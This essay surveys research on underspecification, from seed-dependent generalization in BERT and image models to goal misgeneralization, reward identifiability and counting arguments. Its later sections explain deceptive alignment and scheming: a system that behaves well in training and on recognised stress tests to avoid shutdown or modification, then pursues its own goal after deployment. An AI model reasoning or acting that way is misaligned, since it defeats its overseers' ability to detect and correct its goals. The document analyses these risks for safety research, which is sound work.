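# Underspecification as a threat model for learned values and goals

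## Underspecification and the evidence from syntax and vision

A machine learning training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that score equally well on data resembling its training data but behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave the standard account in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), with examples from image recognition, language processing, genetics and hospital records.

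Researchers in AI safety have since asked whether the same thing happens to values and goals. If an AI system's training data fit an unintended goal as well as the intended one, the trained system might have either, and ordinary testing would give the same score in both cases. The feared result is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers disagree about how realistic this is. Some think training does leave goals open, some think that what a model learned earlier settles them, and some doubt that there is a single goal to settle. The evidence for underspecification itself comes mostly from work on grammar and photographs, and any argument about values has to start from that evidence.

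A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. To check that the model has done more than memorise, engineers score it on a held-out test, which uses examples kept out of training but drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A number called the random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Many systems are trained twice, first on a large general corpus (pretraining) and then on a smaller set that shapes the model for a task (fine-tuning).

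No finite set of examples determines the right answer for inputs unlike them. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 will probably continue with 8, though infinitely many rules fit those three numbers. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to arrive at some solutions that fit its data rather than others.

### The definition

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of risk. Let P be the distribution from which the training examples come, and let a model's risk be its average loss on fresh examples from P, which the held-out test estimates. Let F* be the set of models that a training procedure could return whose risk is so near the minimum that the differences do not matter. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many models that extrapolate differently to inputs unlike those from P. It may return a model that behaves well on such inputs or one that behaves badly, since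 both score the same on the only test the procedure applies. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has a whole line of solutions, and which one a solver returns depends on where the solver starts.

Underspecification is easy to confuse with structural failure, a more familiar way for a model to fail on new inputs. In structural failure, using the wrong feature improves accuracy on the training data, and every run fails in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information in the training photographs because a doctor had already judged those lesions, perhaps using facts not visible in the picture. The most accurate possible model on that data would use the ink, so neither a new seed nor a larger held-out set would help.

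With underspecification, some model in F* does what the designers want without losing held-out accuracy, but nothing guarantees that training will select it. Fixing a structural failure means giving up some accuracy on the original distribution or changing the data, whereas fixing underspecification may not reduce accuracy. One of D'Amour and colleagues' models predicted kidney injury from hospital records and relied on the time of day to a degree that varied with the seed. When they removed the timestamps from its inputs in a preliminary test, held-out performance stayed the same.

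### A worked example: forecasting an epidemic

The cleanest illustration in the paper involves no neural network at all. Epidemiologists often use a model that divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. Its equation for the infected is

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everybody is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation shrinks to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts fix that difference and nothing else.

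If β = 0.5 and D = 5 days, the growth rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a day. It is also 0.3 if β = 0.4 and D = 10 days, since 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Cases double about every 2.3 days under both settings, so a forecaster with only the early counts has no grounds for choosing between them. But the reproduction number, the number of people one case infects at the start, is βD, which is 2.5 under the first setting and 4 under the second.

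By the same equations, infections peak when S has fallen to N/(βD), at which point the infected share of the population is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). That share is about 23% for a reproduction number (βD) of 2.5 and about 40% for one of 4. In a city of a million, the two forecasts differ by about 170,000 people infected at the peak.

These pairs are fairly moderate. With growth fixed at 0.3 a day, the reproduction number is 1 + 0.3D, so an infectious period of half a day would also fit the early counts but imply a peak below 1%. This is how D'Amour and colleagues could plot two forecasts that matched the observed data but differed by orders of magnitude at the peak. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the arbitrary starting value of D.

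More early case counts would not have helped, because they would only have made the estimate of 0.3 more precise. Epidemiologists resolve the ambiguity with other kinds of information, such as studies of how long patients shed virus (which bear on D) and surveys of how often people meet (which bear on β).

Neural networks are prone to the same problem because they usually have more weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed this mathematically for a simple network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. In the limit of large size, two networks with different random first layers have indistinguishable held-out error, yet the functions they compute are nearly as different as that error allows. A small shift of the inputs can then roughly triple the error of one network while hardly affecting the other. The shift has to be chosen for that particular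 network, so the result shows that such disagreements exist but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

### How to test for it

Nobody can write down F* for a large network and inspect it, so D'Amour and colleagues sample from it. They retrain the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed, and confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal. Then they run stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal differences between models with similar held-out scores. Some stress tests compare scores across groups in the data, such as skin types. Others shift the inputs, for example by adding blur. A third kind changes one detail, such as the gender of a noun, to check whether the output changes.

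To demonstrate underspecification, the spread in stress-test scores has to be large compared with the spread in held-out scores, or with the gaps between different kinds of model. It should also be hard to predict from the held-out scores. If the best models on one test were reliably the best on the other, the original models were not really equivalent, and a stricter held-out test would have been enough. Finally, the models should differ systematically, in a way that matches a recognisable feature of the task, and not just through scattered errors.

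The method understates the problem because changing the seed explores only a small neighbourhood of F*. Varying other arbitrary decisions, such as the learning rate or the initialization scheme, would probably expose more of it. So while a spread across seeds is good evidence of underspecification, the lack of a spread is only weak evidence against it.

### Syntax: one hundred copies of BERT

A year before the general account appeared, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reported an experiment on BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018. The researchers fine-tuned BERT one hundred times on the same data. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

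The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The training data, MNLI, contain many pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first and follows from it. A model can therefore do equally well by answering yes whenever the words overlap or by working out who did what to whom. The stress test, HANS, distinguishes these strategies with pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words although the first does not imply the second.

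All hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. Any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and all hundred got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong. But on sentences with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so most of the models were applying the wrong rule fairly consistently, and a few relied on it less. On sentences with a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors"), accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

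Accuracy varied little in some categories. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", a model should not infer that the senators helped the managers, but the hundred models scored between 0% and 4% on such cases. The training data did not force this error, even though every model failed as it would in a structural failure. Other models have since learned to handle such sentences from the same data, as the results on scale below show. Several rules fitted the data, and all hundred runs learned the same bad one.

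The loss surface plots the loss against every possible setting of a model's weights, and training moves downhill on it. McCoy and colleagues suggested that this surface has many low points and that a learner with weak inductive biases is equally likely to reach any of them. As remedies, they proposed models with stronger biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

Later work on the same hundred models gave this picture some support. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) blended the weights of pairs of models in varying proportions, tracing a straight line between them across the loss surface. The loss stayed low along the whole line when both models did well on HANS or both did badly, but rose to a ridge in the middle when one did well and the other badly. The models therefore sat in separate basins that corresponded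 to their strategies. Those in the larger basin were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one relied on an unordered bag of words. The ridges appear in the loss on ordinary MNLI data, so the stress test isn't needed to see them. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the ten best and ten worst of the hundred models and found that their inner workings are almost interchangeable for about the first three quarters of the network and differ in the last layers.

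More training might not have fixed all the bad models. Juneja and colleagues tracked training runs on a related task, recognising paraphrases. Models near the border between basins sometimes moved into the better one, but models deep inside the worse basin only moved further into it.

The models were not perfectly equivalent, because the held-out scores of the two MNLI clusters also differed significantly, though only within that narrow band. In image classifiers, by contrast, researchers had mostly found that all runs land in a single basin, after accounting for the fact that a network's neurons can be reordered without changing what it computes. Separate basins may be more common in language than in vision.

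### Images, and how much of the spread is noise

Vision models also differ from run to run, but by less. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model pretrained on about 300 million images, thirty times, starting each run from the same pretrained weights. They stress-tested the models on corrupted versions of the ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses.

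| Test | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the spread on pixelated images is more than twenty times the spread on clean ones, and a run's score on clean images barely predicts its score on corrupted ones. The bigger model is far more accurate everywhere, but its runs vary less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images and more on images with altered contrast.

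Some spread is inevitable on any finite test, because if two equally good models make different scattered mistakes, one will score slightly higher by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the variation between runs is due to this kind of luck. The method assumes that if 36% of runs classify an image correctly, a new run has a 36% chance of doing so, independently of how it does on the other images. Combining these probabilities predicts how much total scores should vary when all runs are equally good, and only variation beyond that counts as a real difference in quality.

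On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, 60,000 runs had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and coin flips alone predicted 0.145. Nearly all of the apparent difference between lucky and unlucky seeds was noise. On ImageNet the observed figure was 0.118 points and the genuine part 0.034. Seeds that did well on one half of the CIFAR-10 test images did no better than average on the other half. For ordinary held-out tests, then, the sceptic is right. Retraining gives models of practically identical quality, even though they make different individual mistakes. (It takes very little to change the mistakes. Multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 altered the final predictions almost as much as a new seed did.)

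The noise explanation fails on shifted images. Across a thousand runs, Jordan found genuine standard deviations of 0.18 points on ObjectNet and on a set of artistic renderings, and 0.26 on sketches, which is five to eight times the ImageNet figure. Underspecification predicts this pattern of equal quality on the training distribution and real differences away from it. These results establish that the effect exists, but a quarter of a point will rarely matter. The evidence that the effect can be large comes from severe corruptions and, much more, from syntax, where equal models ranged from 0% to 66%, a wider spread than test-set luck could plausibly produce.

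### Stereotypes

One of D'Amour and colleagues' experiments comes closer than the rest to something one might call a value. They pretrained the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters, five times, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each of the five resulting models twenty times, producing a hundred models. The task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. All the models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

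The stress test measured gender stereotypes. For each profession, such as doctor, the researchers compared how similar a model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". A model with no gendered association for doctors should give both pairs the same rating. The researchers then measured how closely the gap between the ratings correlated with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. Earlier research on pronouns had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the random seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the model's design.

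The models that relied most on stereotypes were not noticeably better or worse at the tasks. The rank correlation between performance and stereotyping was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. The tasks neither required nor penalised stereotyping, so how much a model stereotyped depended on chance.

Part of the spread in stereotyping may come from the known instability of fine-tuning the larger BERT, which makes the size of the effect less certain. Jordan singles out this model as an exception to the rule that retraining yields equal quality. When he fine-tuned it a thousand times on a small paraphrase dataset, the genuine standard deviation was 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller BERT. Other researchers say a gentler training schedule can reduce this instability. The pretraining seed also mattered, though, since models from the same pretraining run clustered together,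 especially on pronouns. Unstable fine-tuning does not obviously explain that clustering.

The experiment shows that underspecification can affect traits that people care about morally and that the main task does not constrain. Its relevance to values is also open to question, because a skewed similarity score is an association rather than a goal, and the model does nothing to bring about a world with fewer female doctors.

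### What happens at larger scale

All of these models are old and small by the standards of 2026. There is some evidence that bigger models reliably find the better rule. If they do, the results from the hundred BERTs may be of only historical interest.

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) tested several models on the word-overlap part of HANS. The most successful was the large version of RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but had more pretraining on more text. After six passes through the MNLI data, it scored 92.4% on the cases that break the word-overlap rule and 99.6% on those that obey it. Passives make up a fifth of the hard cases, so it cannot have failed on nearly all of them, as all hundred BERTs did. Such differences were barely visible on the held-out test. After one pass through the data, the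 large RoBERTa scored only two points higher than the small one on held-out examples, but 81% against 10% on the hard cases.

Longer training also improved accuracy on the hard cases, but not always because the model had learned the distinction. Between the first and sixth passes, the small BERT rose from 3.6% to 43.5% on the hard cases but fell from 97% to 62% on the easy ones. Its average over both was barely better than guessing at either point, so it had mostly become more likely to answer no. The large RoBERTa did learn the distinction. Bandel and colleagues report the median of six runs for each model, which shows that the typical run improved but gives little indication of whether the runs came to agree.

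In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how results vary across random seeds. They took two language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the last layers, and retrained each with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into one cluster that learned to answer in the required format and one that never did. All 80 runs of the larger model succeeded. Small networks trained on addition also split into two clusters when tested on longer numbers than any in training, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with network size. On this account, scale makes the good outcome more probable, and there is no fixed size at which a skill appears.

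Language models pretrained from scratch with different random seeds also differ in their predictions, by an amount that changes during training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) combines 45 new pretraining runs with five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used half of these seeds to measure how far apart the models' next-word predictions were over the course of training. The models first grew more alike as they learned which words are common. They then grew apart as they began to use context, even though all of them were getting better at prediction. Later the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Predictions converged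 for frequent words and for grammatical words such as "the", but for rare words they ended further apart than before training.

None of this is visible in the overall score. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only about 0.008 in the loss across runs of a 300-million-parameter language model and notes that this fits earlier findings such as Jordan's.

Scale therefore probably fixes many cases like the hundred BERTs. But the largest language model that any of these studies retrained repeatedly has 1.5 billion parameters, and even there the seeds affected only the last layers and what followed, so applying the results to current systems requires a large extrapolation. A more important reservation for values is that in most of these examples the better rule also predicts the training data slightly better. A few MNLI examples, fewer than one in a thousand,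 contradict the word-overlap rule, and a large enough model can learn from them. If two goals agree on every training example, a larger model has no such examples to learn from, so its choice between them would depend on inductive bias alone. The syntax results do not show whether that bias becomes more uniform, or better, with scale.

### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about underspecified values tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

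*Underdetermination by the data* means that several goals (or rules) fit the training data equally well. This is a property of the data, so it can hold even if every training run learns the same goal or rule. The passive sentences come close to an example. All hundred BERTs got them wrong in the same way, although the correct rule also fit the training data.

*Run-to-run variation* is a difference between models trained identically except for the random seed. The swapped subjects and objects are the clearest case, and researchers have since reported differences between seeds in reward models, which score other models' outputs during training. Such variation implies that the data did not fully determine what the models learned. That can be true even when the runs agree, because a strong inductive bias could be what makes them agree.

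*Dependence on prior training* means that models that learned different things before will learn different things from the same fine-tuning data. The evidence is only suggestive. In D'Amour and colleagues' stereotype experiment, the final models differed depending on the pretraining run they came from, but those runs differed in their random seed, not their text. Bandel and colleagues' results are closer to direct evidence. After the same number of passes through the same fine-tuning data, the large BERT scored 68% on the hard cases and the large RoBERTa scored 92%.

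A developer who retrains a model ten times and sees the same behaviour each time has evidence only that the behaviour doesn't vary between runs. All ten copies could share a goal that nobody intended, and a different pretrained model might have learned a different goal from the same fine-tuning data.

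## The case that training leaves a model's goals open

If training data can fit two rules of grammar equally well, they can presumably fit two goals equally well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers a trained model that searches for plans that score well on some internal objective. Designers choose the objective that training rewards, but they do not directly choose the model's internal one. Training selects models by their outputs on the training data, so it does not rule out any internal objective that produces good outputs there.

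People who take this argument seriously disagree about how worried to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the bleakest version. In an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely many such things at once, so nobody could predict what it would pursue if it became much smarter. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this concern has "real force" but finds it less worrying, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that developers do not need to build systems whose long-term aims would be safe to pursue to the extreme. Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but his 2025 essay is titled *Alignment remains a hard,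 unsolved problem*.

### The threat model

A threat model is an account of how harm could come about. This one has four links, and harm by this route requires all of them:

1. Several goals fit the training data.
2. Training can produce a system that has an unintended one.
3. Held-out tests do not reveal it.
4. A capable system acts on the unintended goal in situations where the goals call for different actions.

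To show that several goals fit a model's training, one has to name a second goal that would lead to the same actions in the training situations, or to actions that score nearly as well. This is often easy because, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization*, many features of the world never change during training. They imagine an AI system that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so a goal of booking restaurants would fit the training data as well as a goal of arranging whatever she prefers. Once the pandemic began, a system with the restaurant goal would keep booking restaurants and might try to talk her out of a video call.

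The claim is harder to establish for a real language model, because one has to know what the feedback rewarded. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it answered a question about shoplifting with detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that its fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, which would have left open whether the model should always be informative or only when that does no harm. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case the feedback taught the behaviour directly, and the example is not one of underspecification.

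Only experiments can show whether training ever produces an unintended goal, and one clear case is enough to show that it can. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) cites an agent that Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded for opening boxes with keys. The agent kept collecting keys even when it already had more than it could use. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often this happens. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They also concede that their account does not predict which goal a system will learn. They propose varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how often an unintended goal appears.

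If two goals agree across the whole training distribution, a held-out test drawn from that distribution cannot separate them. Stress tests might also miss the difference, but that is less certain. To find out, researchers would need audits in which testers search for an unintended goal without knowing what it is.

The last link has the least evidence. It requires that the goal and the competence both persist in new situations, and that the system have enough power to do damage. Shah and colleagues rely on invented stories here. In one, a programming assistant learns to pursue clicks on the button that accepts its code, and eventually steals billions of dollars to bribe people to click it. They call the story "quite implausible" as a forecast but know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen. For the most capable systems, even a single failure might be unacceptable. In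 *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the basic problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

### When two rewards amount to the same goal

Some differences between goals do not affect behaviour, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning shows which ones. In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if it earns the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

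Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that designers can add to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

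[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the matching term in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the matching term in the third, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that any state that ends the run has a potential of zero. The agent's choices do not affect where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The derivation does not depend on how the environment works, so the two rewards are interchangeable in every environment. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also preserves the ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change may lead to worse policies.

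Suppose a maze is a corridor of five squares. The agent starts on square 3, moves one square at a time and stops when it reaches either end. In the training maze, the exit is on square 5, which is also the only red square. The designers' reward gives 1 for stepping onto the exit, and a rival reward gives 1 for stepping onto red. Under both rewards, an agent that walks right gets 0 for its first step and 1 for its second, which is discounted to 0.9 with γ = 0.9.

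We can shape the exit reward with a potential of 0.5 on square 4 and zero elsewhere. The shaped reward gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the step from 3 to 4 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the step from 4 to 5. The discounted total is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before. An agent that steps onto square 4 and back gains 0.45 and then loses 0.45 after discounting, so it gains nothing by pacing back and forth.

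In the new maze the exit stays on square 5, but square 1 is now the red one. The table gives the total reward for walking straight to each end.

| Route | Exit reward | Red reward | Shaped exit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze, right to the red exit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Training maze, left to the empty end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New maze, right to the exit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| New maze, left to the red square | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

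The exit reward and the shaped reward assign different values to individual steps but lead to the same behaviour in both mazes. The red reward matches the exit reward on every step in the training maze, so no amount of experience there could distinguish the two, yet they lead the agent in opposite directions in the new maze.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity of this kind different sorts of data leave in reward learning. In reward learning, an algorithm infers a reward function from human demonstrations or from people's comparisons of two courses of action. The reward function is partially identifiable if unlimited data would still leave several candidates. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the candidates give the same result. For finding an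 optimal policy in the environment that produced the data, the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they show which of two outcomes a person prefers but not by how much, which matters when actions have uncertain results.

The guarantee disappears if the environment changes. Suppose that pressing a button leads to room X or room Y with equal probability, and that the true reward is 1 in either room. A learned reward of 10 for X and −8 for Y has the same average, so pressing the button is worth 1 under both rewards, and demonstrations cannot distinguish them. If the button always leads to Y in the new environment, the true value of pressing it is still 1, but its value under the learned reward is −8. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version. For any action whose consequences change in the new environment, and any value, there is a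 reward function that fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value.

The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that such reward functions exist, but not how likely an algorithm is to choose one. It also assumes that the reward can depend on where the agent ends up, not just on what it does. Data from several environments reduce the ambiguity, much as studies of viral shedding help an epidemiologist narrow down the forecasts that fit early case counts. Applying these results to goals inside a neural network requires a further argument, because a trained network may not contain anything like a reward function. Hubinger and colleagues call the two problems only partially analogous.

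### Why training might favour a proxy goal

A model with an unintended goal can fit the training data as well as a model with the intended one, but Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons why training might be more likely to produce an unintended goal. They were mainly concerned with proxy goals, which are unintended goals that agree with the intended one on the training data.

A proxy can save computation. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. A proxy can also take less space to store, since there are many proxies and some are bound to be simpler than the intended goal.

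Proxies may also be easier for training to reach. Gradient descent works in small steps, so it finds a solution only if a path of fairly steady improvement leads to it. A model that pursues a proxy has to predict how its actions affect the proxy, and one that pursues the intended goal may also need to predict how the proxy affects that goal. If so, pursuit of the proxy would tend to develop first because it is simpler.

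Training may leave a model's goal open even when the data show what is being rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment where pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later and the reward is for light. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a model whose goal is light and a model whose goal is pressing the button both press it as often as they can, and training selects on behavior, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

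These arguments from 2019 are about what training should tend to do, and they were made without measurements. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) notes that an advanced model will have to represent concepts such as honesty and human values in detail whatever its goal is, so a simpler goal might save very little. Training also works against a proxy whenever pursuing it lowers the score.

### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

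The BERT models that learned the wrong rule about word overlap did no damage beyond giving wrong answers. A system with a wrong goal could do more harm because it could still use its abilities to pursue that goal.

Shah and colleagues build this into their definition of goal misgeneralization. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. They count its behaviour as consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally. It also excludes specification gaming, where the designers' feedback rewarded the wrong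 thing.

One of their examples shows the difference between losing an ability and misdirecting it. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

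Improvements that would normally help can therefore make matters worse. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores them. Better predictions reduce blunders, but if the scoring is biased, they also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. In the new corridor maze, suppose an agent aims for the red square but navigates so badly that it ends up at the other end, where the exit is, in 40% of its attempts. If its error rate falls to 1%, it will reach the exit in only 1% of its attempts.

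Scale helped in the syntax experiments, but this offers limited reassurance about a model's goals, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing whatever goal it has.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons

A model that understands how its developers train and test it might behave well to avoid the consequences of behaving badly. Shah and colleagues describe two imaginary systems, A1 and A2, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. A1 does its task as the designers intended. A2 has an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly, which would prevent it from achieving that goal. It therefore behaves exactly as A1 does in training, and a process that scores only behaviour could produce either system.

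The usual remedies for underspecification do not separate these two. Adding a training maze whose exit is not on the red square would distinguish an agent that seeks exits from one that seeks red, but A2 would work out what the designers wanted in that maze too, and do it. A stress test would fail for the same reason if A2 recognised it as a test.

Hubinger and colleagues call A2's condition deceptive alignment and set out three requirements for it. The model's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights, so that it has a reason to avoid modification. The model must understand that training is selecting it for some objective and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

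They illustrate the incentive with a robot on a grid of nine squares. The designers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five attempts, two during training and three after deployment. If it goes to B in training, an update replaces its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, training leaves its objective unchanged and it reaches B three times after deployment. More generally, going to B during training yields one visit, while waiting yields one for each attempt after deployment, so waiting yields more visits whenever there are at least two such attempts.

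The example assumes that the robot knows the whole schedule and that good behaviour fully protects its objective. Carlsmith, who calls models like A2 schemers if they seek power, doubts the second assumption. Training continues to adjust a model's weights after it starts to behave well for strategic reasons, and those adjustments might change its goals anyway. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could lower performance. And before a model understands its situation, training penalises such long-term goals whenever they lead it to sacrifice reward. He still put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and was trained by the standard methods of 2023 on long, varied, real-world tasks.

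### Counting goals

Much of the case that an unintended goal is likely, not just possible, comes from counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from it will probably be an X. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned this way when they wrote that most models that do well in an ambiguous training environment will have an unintended objective. Only one of the objectives that are indistinguishable in that environment is the intended one.

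Carlsmith applies the argument to schemers. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, a model that simply does what training rewards has to value gold coins or something very closely correlated with them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these might give it a reason to collect coins now to gain power later. Many more goals seem to fit a schemer than the first kind of model.

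Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all 992 training sums right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those functions give arbitrary answers to every other sum. A function drawn at random from the set would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new sum right, but the network learned to add.

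Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data and fail on everything else. These networks had weights quite close to those of networks that generalized well, but ordinary training did not find them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the mistake is to give every possibility equal probability, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it does not" gives any event a 50% chance.

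Defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count settings of a network's weights rather than functions, because training searches over weights. Suppose a tiny network has 100 bits of weights. If a general rule for addition uses 20 of them, the other 80 can have any values, so 2⁸⁰ settings implement the rule. If memorising the training answers uses 60 bits, only 2⁴⁰ settings do that. The rule has about a trillion times as many settings, so counting them correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

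The corresponding step for goals is to weight each one by how easily training finds it. The chance of an unintended goal is then the total weight of the unintended goals divided by the total weight of all the goals that fit. If a thousand unintended goals are each as easy to find as the intended one, an unintended goal is 99.9% likely. If the intended goal is ten thousand times easier to find than each of the others, the chance drops to about 9%.

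With this reply, the argument survives the addition example, but the count becomes much less important. One critic in the discussion beneath Belrose and Pope's essay compares the problem to estimating the bias of a coin that has landed heads 600 times in 1,000. Almost every guess about the bias is wrong, yet one can be confident that it is close to 0.6. A defender responds that simplicity does not favour the intended goal, because a specification that leaves the goal to chance is very short, and almost any long-term goal would give a capable model a reason to produce the right answers in training. That response depends on the model already being able to scheme, so it is much weaker for simple agents that cannot.

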